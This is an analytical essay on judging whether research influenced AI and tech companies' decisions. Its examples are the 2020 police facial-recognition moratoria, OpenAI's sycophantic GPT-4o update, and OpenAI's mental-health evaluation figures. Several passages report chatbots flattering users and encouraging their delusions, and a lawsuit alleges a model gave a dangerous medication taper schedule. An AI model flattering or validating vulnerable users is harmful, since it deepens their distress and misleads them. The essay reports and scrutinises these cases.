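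Contribution analysis suits the evidence outsiders have, but it depends a good deal on the evaluator's judgment. Lemire, Nielsen and Dybdal argued in 2012 that it gave evaluators too little practical guidance on handling alternative explanations, which is the part that matters most here. A researcher can write a plausible story about their own study and sincerely believe they have considered the alternatives. Combining the method with explicit likelihood ratios, as Befani and Stedman-Bryce do, at least makes the evaluator state how well each alternative explains the evidence.

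### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Neither method divides the credit. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for a way of doing so that comes from game theory. He starts from the usual formula for counterfactual impact:

impact of an agent = value of the world with the agent − value of the world without the agent

This is the but-for test with numbers, and it goes wrong when several agents are involved. In the example, it gives the lawsuit, the study and the press coverage an impact of zero each. It can also give too much credit. If there had been no lawsuit, the change would have needed both the study and the press coverage, so each would have an impact of 1. The researchers' funder and the newspaper could then each claim credit for the entire change, and anyone adding up their reports would count two changes.

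To calculate Shapley values, we list every order in which the causes could have arrived and note which one tips the lab into acting.

| Order of arrival | Cause that tips the lab |
|---|---|
| Lawsuit, research, press | Lawsuit |
| Lawsuit, press, research | Lawsuit |
| Research, lawsuit, press | Lawsuit |
| Press, lawsuit, research | Lawsuit |
| Research, press, lawsuit | Press |
| Press, research, lawsuit | Research |

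The lawsuit is what changes the lab's behavior in four of the six orders, so its share is 4/6. Research and press get 1/6 each. The shares always add up to the whole effect, so no credit is counted twice, and causes that contribute equally get equal shares.

A share of 1/6 doesn't mean there is a 17% chance that the study influenced the lab, because the calculation assumes we already know that all three causes were present and how the lab would respond to any combination of them. It also doesn't mean that the study produced a sixth of the fall in pleading, because the six orders are hypothetical and count equally, whatever really happened first. If the lab acted on the lawsuit before the study came out, the study had no effect, but the formula still gives it 1/6 unless we change the inputs.

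The shares also depend heavily on the rule we assume for the lab. Suppose the plaintiffs could not have sued without the study's findings, and everything else is as before. The lab now acts only if there is a study and at least one of the other two. Across the six orders, research gets 4/6, and the lawsuit and the press get 1/6 each. Research now passes the but-for test too. The result reversed because of one fact about how the lawyers prepared their case, which an outsider can sometimes check by reading the complaint.

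Critics object that Shapley values can lead to bad decisions about what to do next. Suppose a newspaper has already paid for an investigation that will produce 15 units of benefit if someone also funds a study, and nothing otherwise. The funder could instead support another project that will produce 10 units without anyone's help. The study's Shapley share is half of 15, or 7.5, so a funder who maximizes their own share will choose the other project, producing 10 units instead of 15. The funder can avoid this by treating the newspaper's commitment as fixed, which amounts to going back to the ordinary counterfactual. Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit for something that has already happened.

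### Caused it, brought it forward or shaped its form

People who credit a study often mean something weaker than "the lab would never have acted without it," and these weaker claims are easier to support. Each claim is that a different outcome would not have happened without the study.

If the study caused the change, the lab would not have made it without the study, or not for years. The most convincing evidence is that the lab had considered the change and refused, then made it after the study came out, with no other new pressure in between. It also helps if a comparison company faced the same lawsuits and press coverage, had no study of its own product, and changed nothing.

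If the study only made the lab act sooner, we should expect to find that the lab was already working on the change before the study, along with some sign that it then moved up its schedule. For example, it might have released a fix separately after planning to include it in the next model, or launched the fix in English before the other languages were ready.

If the study shaped the form of the change, then without it the lab would have acted at about the same time but done something different. Evidence for this comes from details of the change that the other causes don't explain. Suppose the lawsuit concerned a teenager, but the lab stopped the pleading for all users and set a limit that matches one in the study. The lawsuit explains why the lab acted then, and the study is the best explanation of the limit. Comparing labs also helps, because a pressure they all faced equally cannot by itself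 explain why they responded differently.

### The June 2020 withdrawals from police facial recognition

George Floyd died on May 25, 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer knelt on his neck, and protests spread across the United States. Within 17 days of his death, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had announced limits on selling facial recognition software, which police use to match a face against a database. Auditors had been publishing evidence of racial bias in all three companies' face software, and campaigners had spent about two years asking Amazon to stop selling its software to the police.

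| Company | Date | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | June 8 | It no longer offers "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software to anyone. |
| Amazon | June 10 | It bars police from using its software, Rekognition, for one year. |
| Microsoft | June 11 | It will not sell facial recognition to US police until there is a national law. |

The protests are the obvious explanation for the timing. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts recalls that Amazon and Microsoft had rebuffed the organization's demand to stop selling to governments and took real action only after Floyd's murder. So the research and campaigning had not been enough by themselves, but they may still have been necessary, because the protests might not have been enough either. The protests were about police violence in general, which leaves open why these companies responded by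 restricting facial recognition in particular.

The evidence that the protests led IBM to leave the face recognition business is weaker than the company's letter to Congress suggests. The letter, which announced the decision, named George Floyd and two other victims and cited no study (IBM, 2020). But Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reports an IBM representative as saying that the company had reached its decisions over a period of months and had already told customers. Floyd had died only two weeks before the letter. If the representative was right, the protests cannot have started IBM's decision, though they may have determined when and how it told the public.

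Several other factors could also explain IBM's exit from facial recognition. Arvind Krishna had become chief executive in April. Consumer Reports noted that IBM's facial recognition business trailed its competitors', and The Express Tribune relayed a CNBC report that it brought in no significant revenue. But according to The Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020), a person familiar with the matter described the exit as the culmination of more than two years of criticism over accuracy, racial profiling and mass surveillance. The audits were directly relevant to the criticism about accuracy but much less so to the criticism about mass surveillance, since more accurate software makes surveillance more effective.

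Krishna's letter is some evidence that research shaped what IBM did. He asked that vendors and users test AI for bias and that someone audit and report the results, which is close to what the auditors had been doing. He also recommended that police use more body cameras and data analytics, so IBM still supported other police technology. IBM gave up the product that the audits had discredited, but that product also earned little, so the choice is about equally likely whether the audits or the low revenue drove it.

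IBM also gave up less than the headlines suggested. In 2023 it signed a contract with Britain's Home Office to develop a national biometrics database, which Mark Wilding described as a return to the facial recognition market in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* (Liberty Investigates). IBM replied that the work was consistent with its 2020 commitment, according to WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023). The phrase "general purpose" in that commitment may leave room for such work. Evaluators should therefore establish whether IBM abandoned facial recognition before considering whether research was the cause.

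Amazon is the clearest case in which research was not enough. When privacy groups asked it in 2018 to stop marketing Rekognition to police, Amazon answered that nobody had reported any police abuse of the software and pointed to its benefits (Biometric Update, *Amazon responds to call to stop marketing facial recognition to police*). The following year it disputed the audit of Rekognition. It then reversed itself two days after IBM's letter. Mutale Nkonde, a policy adviser, said IBM's move "really put Amazon in political danger" because Congress was considering a police reform bill (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *The two-year fight to stop Amazon from selling face recognition to the police*, 2020). If she is right, the immediate causes were a competitor's decision and the bill in Congress.

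The only explanation in Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* is that Congress seemed ready to regulate the technology and that a year might give it enough time to do so. Pisani (2020) reported for the Associated Press, in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, that the company did not say why it had acted now. Amazon also faced other pressures. Shareholders had voted on proposals about Rekognition on May 27, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Several cities had banned police use of the technology, and some Amazon employees wanted the sales to stop, according to KSTP's *Amazon bans police use of its face recognition for a year*.

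But the research may have influenced Amazon through Congress. The police reform bill would have limited federal use of facial recognition and banned its use with body-worn cameras, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use*. Kamala Harris, one of the bill's sponsors, had earlier cited *Gender Shades* in letters to federal agencies about the technology. If the audits helped get these limits into the bill, Amazon could truthfully credit Congress and the research would still have had influence. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* calls Buolamwini and Raji's research "instrumental" in revealing the bias, and credits the moratorium to years of pressure from civil society groups and investors. Access Now was one of those groups, so it has a stake in this account.

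The public record doesn't settle how much the research mattered at Amazon. If the company needed both the protests and the research to act, each passes the but-for test and has a Shapley share of one half. If the protests alone would have been enough, the research has a share of zero. The form of the commitment is easier to explain. Amazon set a one-year limit to suit Congress and exempted groups that use Rekognition to find trafficking victims and missing children, and neither term came from an audit of error rates. In May 2021, when the year was almost up, Amazon extended the moratorium, as the ACLU noted. The extension suggests that Amazon was responding to more than the immediate protests.

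The best evidence that research influenced Microsoft predates the protests. In April 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said the company had recently turned down a California police agency that wanted to run face scans on everyone its officers pulled over. According to Claims Journal (2019), he explained that the software had learned mostly from pictures of white people and men, so police would disproportionately hold innocent women and minorities for questioning. His reason closely resembles the finding of *Gender Shades*, and he gave it 13 months before Floyd's death. However, Smith named no study, and his explanation seems to conflict with Microsoft's 2018 announcement that it had sharply reduced errors on darker-skinned people. Both statements could be accurate, because guessing someone's gender and matching them to a suspect are different tasks.

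By comparison, the pledge of June 2020 changed little. Microsoft was not supplying facial recognition to any US police department at the time, and Smith had been asking for a law for two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). He made the pledge conditional on a national law, which he already wanted, and the protests and two rivals' announcements that week explain its timing. The case that the audits influenced Microsoft is strongest for the 2019 refusal, which lost the company a customer when no protests were pressuring it.

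## Independent confirmation from outside the lab

When a lab has explained why it changed something, a second source adds evidence only if it is independent, meaning that it learned the fact some way other than from the lab's statement. A safety engineer who sat in the meeting where the change was decided is an independent source, but a journalist who knows only what she read in the lab's blog post is not, however careful or hostile to the company she is.

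### Ten stories from one blog post

Suppose the lab in the invented case writes in a blog post that the university's study led it to stop the pleading, and ten news outlets report this. Once the post existed, the outlets would have run their stories whether or not it was true, so each story has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the post has a ratio of 5, a reader who began at 20% moves to 56% after reading it and stays there after reading the stories. Someone who treats each story as new evidence as strong as the post will multiply ten 5s together, get a ratio of almost 10 million, and feel certain.

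Many sources are only partly independent. Suppose an engineer who attended the decisive meeting tells a reporter that the study changed the outcome, and his testimony has a likelihood ratio of 10. A colleague who also attended confirms his account, but the two have since talked it over. If his account is true, there is a 90% chance that she confirms it. If it is false, there may still be a 50% chance, because his version has influenced her memory. Her testimony then has a ratio of 1.8, and their combined ratio is 18. It would be 100 if her testimony were independent and as strong as his.

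The best way to judge a source's independence is to ask how they know what they report. When that isn't possible, an investigator can check the source's account for details the lab never published, since the source couldn't have copied those from the lab's announcement.

### Who can confirm a reason

Some sources can confirm why a lab acted. Others can confirm only how its model behaves.

| Source | What outsiders can learn from it | Can it confirm the reason for a decision? |
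|---|---|---|
| Reporter with many inside sources | Arguments and meetings, as participants describe them | Yes, if the informants were close to the decision |
| Former employee | What that person's job exposed them to, up to the day they left | Yes, if they were close to the decision |
| Documents from a lawsuit | What employees wrote to one another at the time | Yes, if the documents cover the decision and become public |
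| Answers compelled by a regulator or parliament | The lab's reply to a precise question | Partly, because the reply is still a self-report |
| Outside evaluator | How the model answered on the days of the test | No |
| Replication of a study | Whether its finding holds with new data or a newer model | No |

A lab's internal documents disclosed in a lawsuit can still count as independent of its public statement, because employees wrote them before anyone asked the company to explain itself. Answers compelled by a regulator are less independent, because lawyers usually draft them knowing what the company has already said. But a regulator can ask exactly what an investigator needs to know, such as the date the team first read the study, and can often punish a false reply.

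### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An automated agent built on Claude played the user in thousands of long conversations, and another copy of Claude scored the replies, usually without being told which model had written them.

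Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested and was somewhat concerned about it in all of them except OpenAI's o3. In the more extreme cases, a model first questioned a simulated user's apparent delusions, then began encouraging them a few turns later. This was especially common in GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate a fault in one of its own best models, so the finding is easier to believe than if it had concerned only a competitor's model.

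Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models are good evidence about behavior because they did not rely on anything OpenAI had written. But the testers used the API, so they could not show what people using ChatGPT saw. Bowman and colleagues also warned that the absolute values of the scores had no meaning, because the scores depended heavily on which 250 starting prompts the testers had chosen.

The tests provide no evidence about cause. Anthropic could not have learned from GPT-4o's replies why OpenAI had trained the model that way, or whether anyone there had acted on research about sycophancy. GPT-5 was not yet available. If Anthropic had later run the same tests on GPT-5 and found less flattery, that would have confirmed an improvement, but either the March studies with MIT or the April backlash would have explained it.

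Anthropic also wrote that OpenAI's results had helped it learn about limitations in its own models. This suggests that outside findings reached the company, but it is a self-report, and Anthropic did not link what it learned to any particular change.

### The New York Times investigation

Reporters got much closer to a decision inside OpenAI in November 2025, when the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with the company's approval, while others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

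In their account of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day after using it.

Before the release, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did what the company calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH felt off because it seemed too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Members set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem as sycophancy. But "performance metrics won out over vibes", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries put it, and OpenAI released HH on April 25.

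The total of 40 interviews is a poor measure of how well any one of these claims is supported. Four employees described HH's results in the A/B tests, three described the Slack channel, and one member of Model Behavior is the stated source for the team's verdict that HH felt off. That is still good sourcing for events inside a private company. However, the interviews that OpenAI approved are close to self-reports and deserve about the same weight as a blog post, unless the speaker admits something embarrassing.

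All the informants could have read OpenAI's postmortem, which came out six months before the Times article. If one of them told the Times that the company had given too much weight to replies users liked, that adds almost nothing, because OpenAI had already said so. The name HH and the Slack channel are better evidence that the Times had information independent of the postmortem.

The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, soon reprinted the article as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* mostly summarizes it, with some material from elsewhere. All three count as one source on the HH decision. The Decoder also used stronger wording, writing that Model Behavior "warned against the release", whereas in the Times the team said that HH felt off. A reader who took the Times and Decoder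 articles for separate reports might conclude that a second outlet had uncovered a more serious objection.

### Where it differs from OpenAI's account

The investigation and the postmortem agree that OpenAI put users' reactions ahead of its testers' doubts. The Times added that those reactions included how often people returned. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, confirmed that the company watches this figure "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to."

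The accounts differ on whether anyone identified the problem before launch. OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times about a Slack channel devoted to it. Both could be true if the team discussed sycophancy but never recorded it as a formal test result. If so, OpenAI's statement was accurate but left readers thinking the company had known less than it did.

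OpenAI told users that it had gone back to a version with more balanced behavior, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, GG, was one of those that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

The Times also reported that work on sycophancy tests had begun before the April failure made it urgent. If so, the backlash sped up the tests but did not cause them. The article names no source for this claim, and a company would like people to believe it, so it needs more support than the article's other claims.

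Hindsight is a problem for the whole account, because by November everyone interviewed knew that users had hated HH. People whose doubts proved right remember them well, and people who had none may keep quiet. It would help to know how often Model Behavior objected to updates. If it had reservations about half of them, its reservations about HH were not much of a warning. The Times also has a stake, since it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since December 2023, as The Indian Express' *‘Largest theft of labour’* notes. Still, several OpenAI executives gave Times reporters interviews on the record, and Wong answered for the company.

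### What the investigation shows about research

OpenAI's postmortem had already made clear that research on sycophancy didn't stop the release. The Times added that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could not plausibly claim that it had no test because no method existed.

The case for influence is stronger after April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI "started to put the puzzle pieces together" from the MIT study, the failed update, and troubling reports from users online and in emails. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, presented his team's work on vulnerable users to the company in June, and OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August.

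This is probably the most direct public evidence that the March studies mattered to OpenAI, but it is weak. The reporters don't name a meeting where anyone used the findings or a decision that the findings changed. If the studies influenced the later work, there might be a 70% chance that reporters with this much access would list them among the causes. If they didn't, the chance might still be 35%, since OpenAI's own staff helped write the studies and would naturally bring them up. That gives a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise a 20% estimate that the studies had influence to 33%. The passage fits conceptual use better than instrumental use, because the reporters say the studies changed how people at OpenAI understood the problem.

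The investigation also found another possible cause of what OpenAI did later in 2025, besides the studies, the backlash and the lawsuit. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said on the record that this put the behavior "on our radar".

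The studies grew out of a worry about how testers responded to ChatGPT's new voice mode in 2024. The testers thanked it more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you", which prompted safety researchers to seek out the team at MIT.

OpenAI then came under commercial pressure in the other direction. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That goal doesn't directly contradict the studies, which found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users, because a company can gain users without each of them spending longer. The plan to allow erotic conversations is more revealing, because OpenAI had already announced it when it said it would ask a new council of experts how erotica might affect users' well-being. The experts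 could still shape the feature, but OpenAI had decided to offer it before hearing from them.

Leaks are selective. Four employees described the Code Orange memo to the Times, presumably because it alarmed them. People rarely leak memos in which a manager approves a safety team's request, so a reader who sees only leaked documents will underestimate how often research changes a lab's decisions.

The Times could cite outside tests to support the claim that GPT-5 behaved better. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the model with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though not at noticing harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT lab also found a marked improvement, except in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Like the cross-tests, these results confirm a change but don't show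 what caused it.

### What lawsuits have brought out

Lawsuits can uncover messages that reporters usually only hear described. In discovery, before trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath.

The main cases about ChatGPT and mental health are in California. Judge Stephen M. Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court brought 12 lawsuits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding in *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3. The plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect terabytes of data and testimony from many company witnesses. Murphy paused the cases and barred new discovery motions until a trial judge took over. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked the public to reserve judgment, arguing that early filings often leave out relevant facts. This argument serves OpenAI's interest, but it is also true of most lawsuits.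 *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called the plaintiffs' motion a "partisan presentation."

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Florida had sued in June. Lawyers also filed four more private suits that they expect to join the California proceeding. The eight states are not independent of one another, because they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. The complaints also rely partly on OpenAI's own public admissions, so they are poor confirmation of anything OpenAI has said.

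Before discovery, a plaintiff can use only public documents, press reports and the user's own chats. The chats are good independent evidence of the model's behavior. In a suit filed on October 27, for example, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that before she died, GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping her medication. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* notes that no court has ruled on the claims. Even if the chats prove everything the parents allege about the model, they can't show what OpenAI's staff knew or why they made their choices.

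The copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers suggests what discovery might add. In September 2026, a court filing revealed private remarks by executives at OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and co-defendant. According to Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*, Turley had said that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. Companies don't put such remarks in blog posts, but these came out 33 months after the Times sued. At that pace, internal messages from the first of the mental health cases, which the Raine family filed in August 2025, would appear in about May 2028.

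The same filing shows why an internal document doesn't always explain a company's decision. In January 2023, Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, wrote in a memo that large-scale copying for AI training might be the "largest theft of labor in human history". Microsoft replied that it employed him to offer divergent perspectives, not to make decisions, The Indian Express reports. That answer suits Microsoft, but it may be correct. The memo proves only that someone at Microsoft held this view, and a memo summarizing a study of emotional reliance would likewise prove only that its author knew of the study. Investigators also need a reply, meeting minutes, or another record showing that the person with authority took the memo into account.

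Discovery can be incomplete as well. In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to penalize OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Lawyers also choose which lines to quote from the material they receive, so a filing is as selective as a leak until the full documents are public.

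Social media companies are several years ahead of the AI labs in this kind of litigation. In August 2026, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland on behalf of a larger group, alleging that it knew of the risks that Facebook and Instagram posed to children and hid them. Meta denied it. Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice* recounts that lawyers at the trial asked the head of Instagram about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teen safety. If staff did keep such findings from him, then the company knew about the research, but it didn't inform the decisions of one of the people best placed to act on it.

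Meta settled the next day, less than ten days into a trial scheduled to run through October. It agreed to pay up to $17 billion and to change how its apps treat minors. The deal came before Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial over teen social*, 2026). A settlement can therefore improve a company's products while ending the inquiry into why it designed them that way. Meta must now give an independent auditor "expansive access to information and resources", according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The auditor may talk to the attorneys general, but that is not public disclosure.

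As of August 28, the settlement still needed a judge's approval (Fortune, 2026). In May, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap also settled the first federal case brought by a school district. The next, from Tucson, is due in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the large technology companies. If the four companies don't settle that case too, a jury may see more of their internal research.

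## Why a lab's own account is hard to verify

Court records take years to come out, and most changes to a chatbot never lead to a lawsuit. Without those records, the public has only the lab's own account of what it changed, why, and how well the change worked. Even an honest account can be impossible for outsiders to check.

### The obstacles

Labs make their decisions in private, so their public accounts can leave out why they made a change, as happened with OpenAI's break reminders. Safety researchers told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the idea of prompting people to pause during very long sessions came from OpenAI's study with MIT. The researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it, and three employees said that some people at the company thought the study was too small and lacked rigor. OpenAI didn't act on the idea for months, until reports emerged of how severe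 the effects were on some users. When it listed the reminders among its improvements in October 2025, it mentioned neither the study nor the delay. If the employees are right, the idea came from the study and users' distress prompted OpenAI to act on it, but nobody could have learned this from the announcement.

Confidentiality agreements usually stop the people who know what happened from talking. Former employees may speak more freely, but their inside knowledge ends when they leave. Steven Adler worked at OpenAI for four years and led its product safety team in 2021. He left in 2024, so when he questioned the company's mental health claims in the New York Times in late 2025, he had to ask for evidence as an outsider.

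A lab also has a stake in what it admits. Crediting research makes it look responsible, while admitting that it knew of a danger can help people who are suing it. PolitiFact reports that seven more parties sued OpenAI that November for wrongful death, negligence and other claims. In the Raine case, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT. It would help the plaintiffs if an OpenAI blog post said that a study had warned the company in March.

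Silence about research is therefore weaker evidence against influence than it looks. In the illustrative table of citations, a lab's failure to mention any research or experts had a likelihood ratio of 0.3, which cut a 20% chance of influence to 7%. Suppose lawyers strike out half of all mentions of research or experts, whether or not they are true. The chance of silence is then 59% if the study had influence and 80% if it had none. The ratio rises to 0.74, and the probability of influence falls only to 16%.

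Labs also rarely change one thing at a time. Along with the new model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added the break reminders, and began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. If fewer users came to harm afterwards, any of these changes could be the reason.

The lab picks the metric, the earlier version to compare with, and the grader, and any of these choices can flatter the result. IBM's result, for example, looked better because it counted only its program's most confident answers. The lab also decides how long the earlier version stays available. OpenAI announced at GPT-5's launch that it was shutting down all its previous models, as Tangermann reports in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*. It brought GPT-4o back because users who had become attached to it complained. Otherwise, nobody could have kept comparing the two models in the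 app.

### OpenAI's report on sensitive conversations

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI reported that more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It estimated that, in live traffic, responses falling short of its desired behavior had dropped by 65 to 80% between the version of GPT-5 released on August 15 and the model released on October 3.

The same day, OpenAI published scores for both versions in the system card addendum. Each score is the share of answers that language models judged free of content OpenAI's policies disallow. The score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health, which here means signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

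The August model scored 0.507, which means it failed 49.3% of the time. The October model scored 0.976, a failure rate of 2.4%, so failures fell by 95%. The table shows this reduction alongside the other two measurements OpenAI published. The suicide scores come from a similar automated test that OpenAI described in its main report.

| Area | Automated test, August to October | Fall in failures on that test | Estimated fall in live traffic | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
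|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 to 0.976 | 95% | about 80% | 42% |
| Psychosis, mania, delusions | 0.273 to 0.926 | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 0.77 to 0.91 | 61% | 65% | 52% |

So the improvement on emotional reliance was 95%, 80% or 42%, depending on which measurement one picks.

#### What the asterisks mean

In the addendum, OpenAI put asterisks on the August scores for emotional reliance and mental health, explaining that these tests did not exist when the August model launched and that it ran them afterwards. OpenAI also wrote that it had built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly.

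A test built from an older model's failures tends to make that model look worse than it is. Suppose two versions of a chatbot each answer one distressed user in ten badly, with no tendency to fail the same users. If the lab replays 1,000 conversations that the older version got wrong, that version may score close to 0% and the newer one will score about 90%, although they are equally good. OpenAI's August model scored much higher than 0%, so the effect was milder there, but part of the jump in scores may still come from how the company chose the cases.

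Results on the eleven older tests in the same table changed much less. Failures fell by 58% at most, and on extremism they rose slightly. This contrast could reflect a favorable test, but it would also appear if OpenAI had focused its training on emotional reliance and mental health and succeeded.

#### Why the headline is lower than the test scores

The headline and the test scores cover different conversations. Live traffic includes many cases that are only mildly difficult, while the tests consist of hard ones, so a model need not improve by the same proportion on both.

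The headline and addendum figures may also be based on different standards. The headline figure counts every response that does not fully comply with what OpenAI wants, while the addendum figure counts only disallowed content. A stiff, unhelpful reply to a lonely user could fail the first standard and pass the second. If the update removed most of the disallowed answers but left many mediocre ones, the headline figure would be smaller. But OpenAI's main report gives what appear to be the same test scores and describes them as compliance with "desired behaviors", so readers can't be certain which standard the graders used.

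The clinicians' figures are harder to reconcile with the rest. OpenAI had implied in August that its model that month was at least as good as GPT-4o on emotional reliance. If so, a model that cut the August model's failures by 80% must have cut GPT-4o's by at least 80% on the same test, but the clinicians found a cut of 42%. Either they judged much harder conversations, or they applied a stricter standard, or the August model was worse than OpenAI had suggested. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, and inconsistent grading makes a measured reduction smaller, as errors by an automated grader do.

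The choice of baseline also affects how much improvement a lab reports. OpenAI compared its October 3 model with the version of GPT-5 from August 15, eight days after launch. Tangermann writes that OpenAI responded to a backlash at the launch by making GPT-5 more sycophantic. If the August 15 version included that change, some of the improvement in October may come from undoing it. The choice may be innocent, since the October 3 model was an update to the August 15 version.

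Even without these problems, a percentage fall means little unless readers know the starting rate. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, but did not say what share of ChatGPT's replies to those users had been bad. An 80% fall could be a drop from 50% to 10%, or from 1% to 0.2%.

Detecting such conversations is also difficult. OpenAI estimated that about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that is the true rate, a detector that catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of the others would, out of 100 million messages, flag 9,000 correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. A small adjustment to such a detector could change the reported rate of bad replies even if the chatbot stayed the same. OpenAI itself warned that small differences in measurement could greatly affect its numbers.

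#### The critics

Adler called the release of these figures a "great first step", but objected that OpenAI had not compared them with rates from the previous few months. Without earlier rates, nobody can tell whether 0.15% is an improvement. His objection concerned how many users were in trouble, not how well the model answered them. He was also responding to Sam Altman's claim that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could soon allow adult content. That plan gave OpenAI a commercial reason to present the problems as under control.

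Three former federal officials, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), objected that OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified problematic exchanges and had not explained why it left out conditions such as substance abuse. They noted that it had not committed to regular updates and had warned that future measurements might not be comparable with the current ones. They also doubted that the clinicians were independent or could change anything when their advice conflicted with revenue.

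They had less support for suggesting that the clinicians only evaluated the model afterwards. OpenAI wrote that some clinicians had drafted ideal responses to mental health prompts, which sounds more like training material. But OpenAI did not say how it used those drafts, so outsiders cannot confirm either reading.

OpenAI wrote in its report that its definitions of emotional reliance build on "our prior work" in the area. This remark matters more than any of the report's percentages for judging whether research changed the model, because it suggests that the research helped determine what OpenAI tested for. The prior work probably includes the March studies with MIT, but OpenAI did not name it in that sentence or say which definitions came from it.

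#### What OpenAI has published since

Sixteen days later, OpenAI released a new model along with new scores for the old ones. The table compares the October addendum with OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which covers the same two versions of GPT-5.

| Test | August and October versions, as scored in October | Same versions, as scored in November |
|---|---|---|
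| Emotional reliance | 0.507 and 0.976 | 0.688 and 0.986 |
| Mental health | 0.273 and 0.926 | 0.251 and 0.944 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 and 0.933 | 0.893 and 0.893 |

The August model's score for emotional reliance rose by 18 points, although nobody had retrained the model. The October addendum implies that the update nearly halved failures on self-harm intent, while the November scores imply that it had no effect on them. OpenAI had warned that the two newest tests might change, but it did not explain these differences. The independent developer Simon Willison complained that the company gave almost no detail about the tests beyond their category names.

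The November document is nonetheless more informative than the October one. In it, OpenAI said that its tests usually consist of very long conversations seeded with bad replies from earlier models, which helps explain why their results differ from those in live traffic. It also reported that GPT-5.1 Instant's failures on the emotional reliance test had risen from 1.4% to 5.5%, which a company that only wanted good publicity would have left out. Early measurements on live users pointed the same way, though with low statistical confidence.

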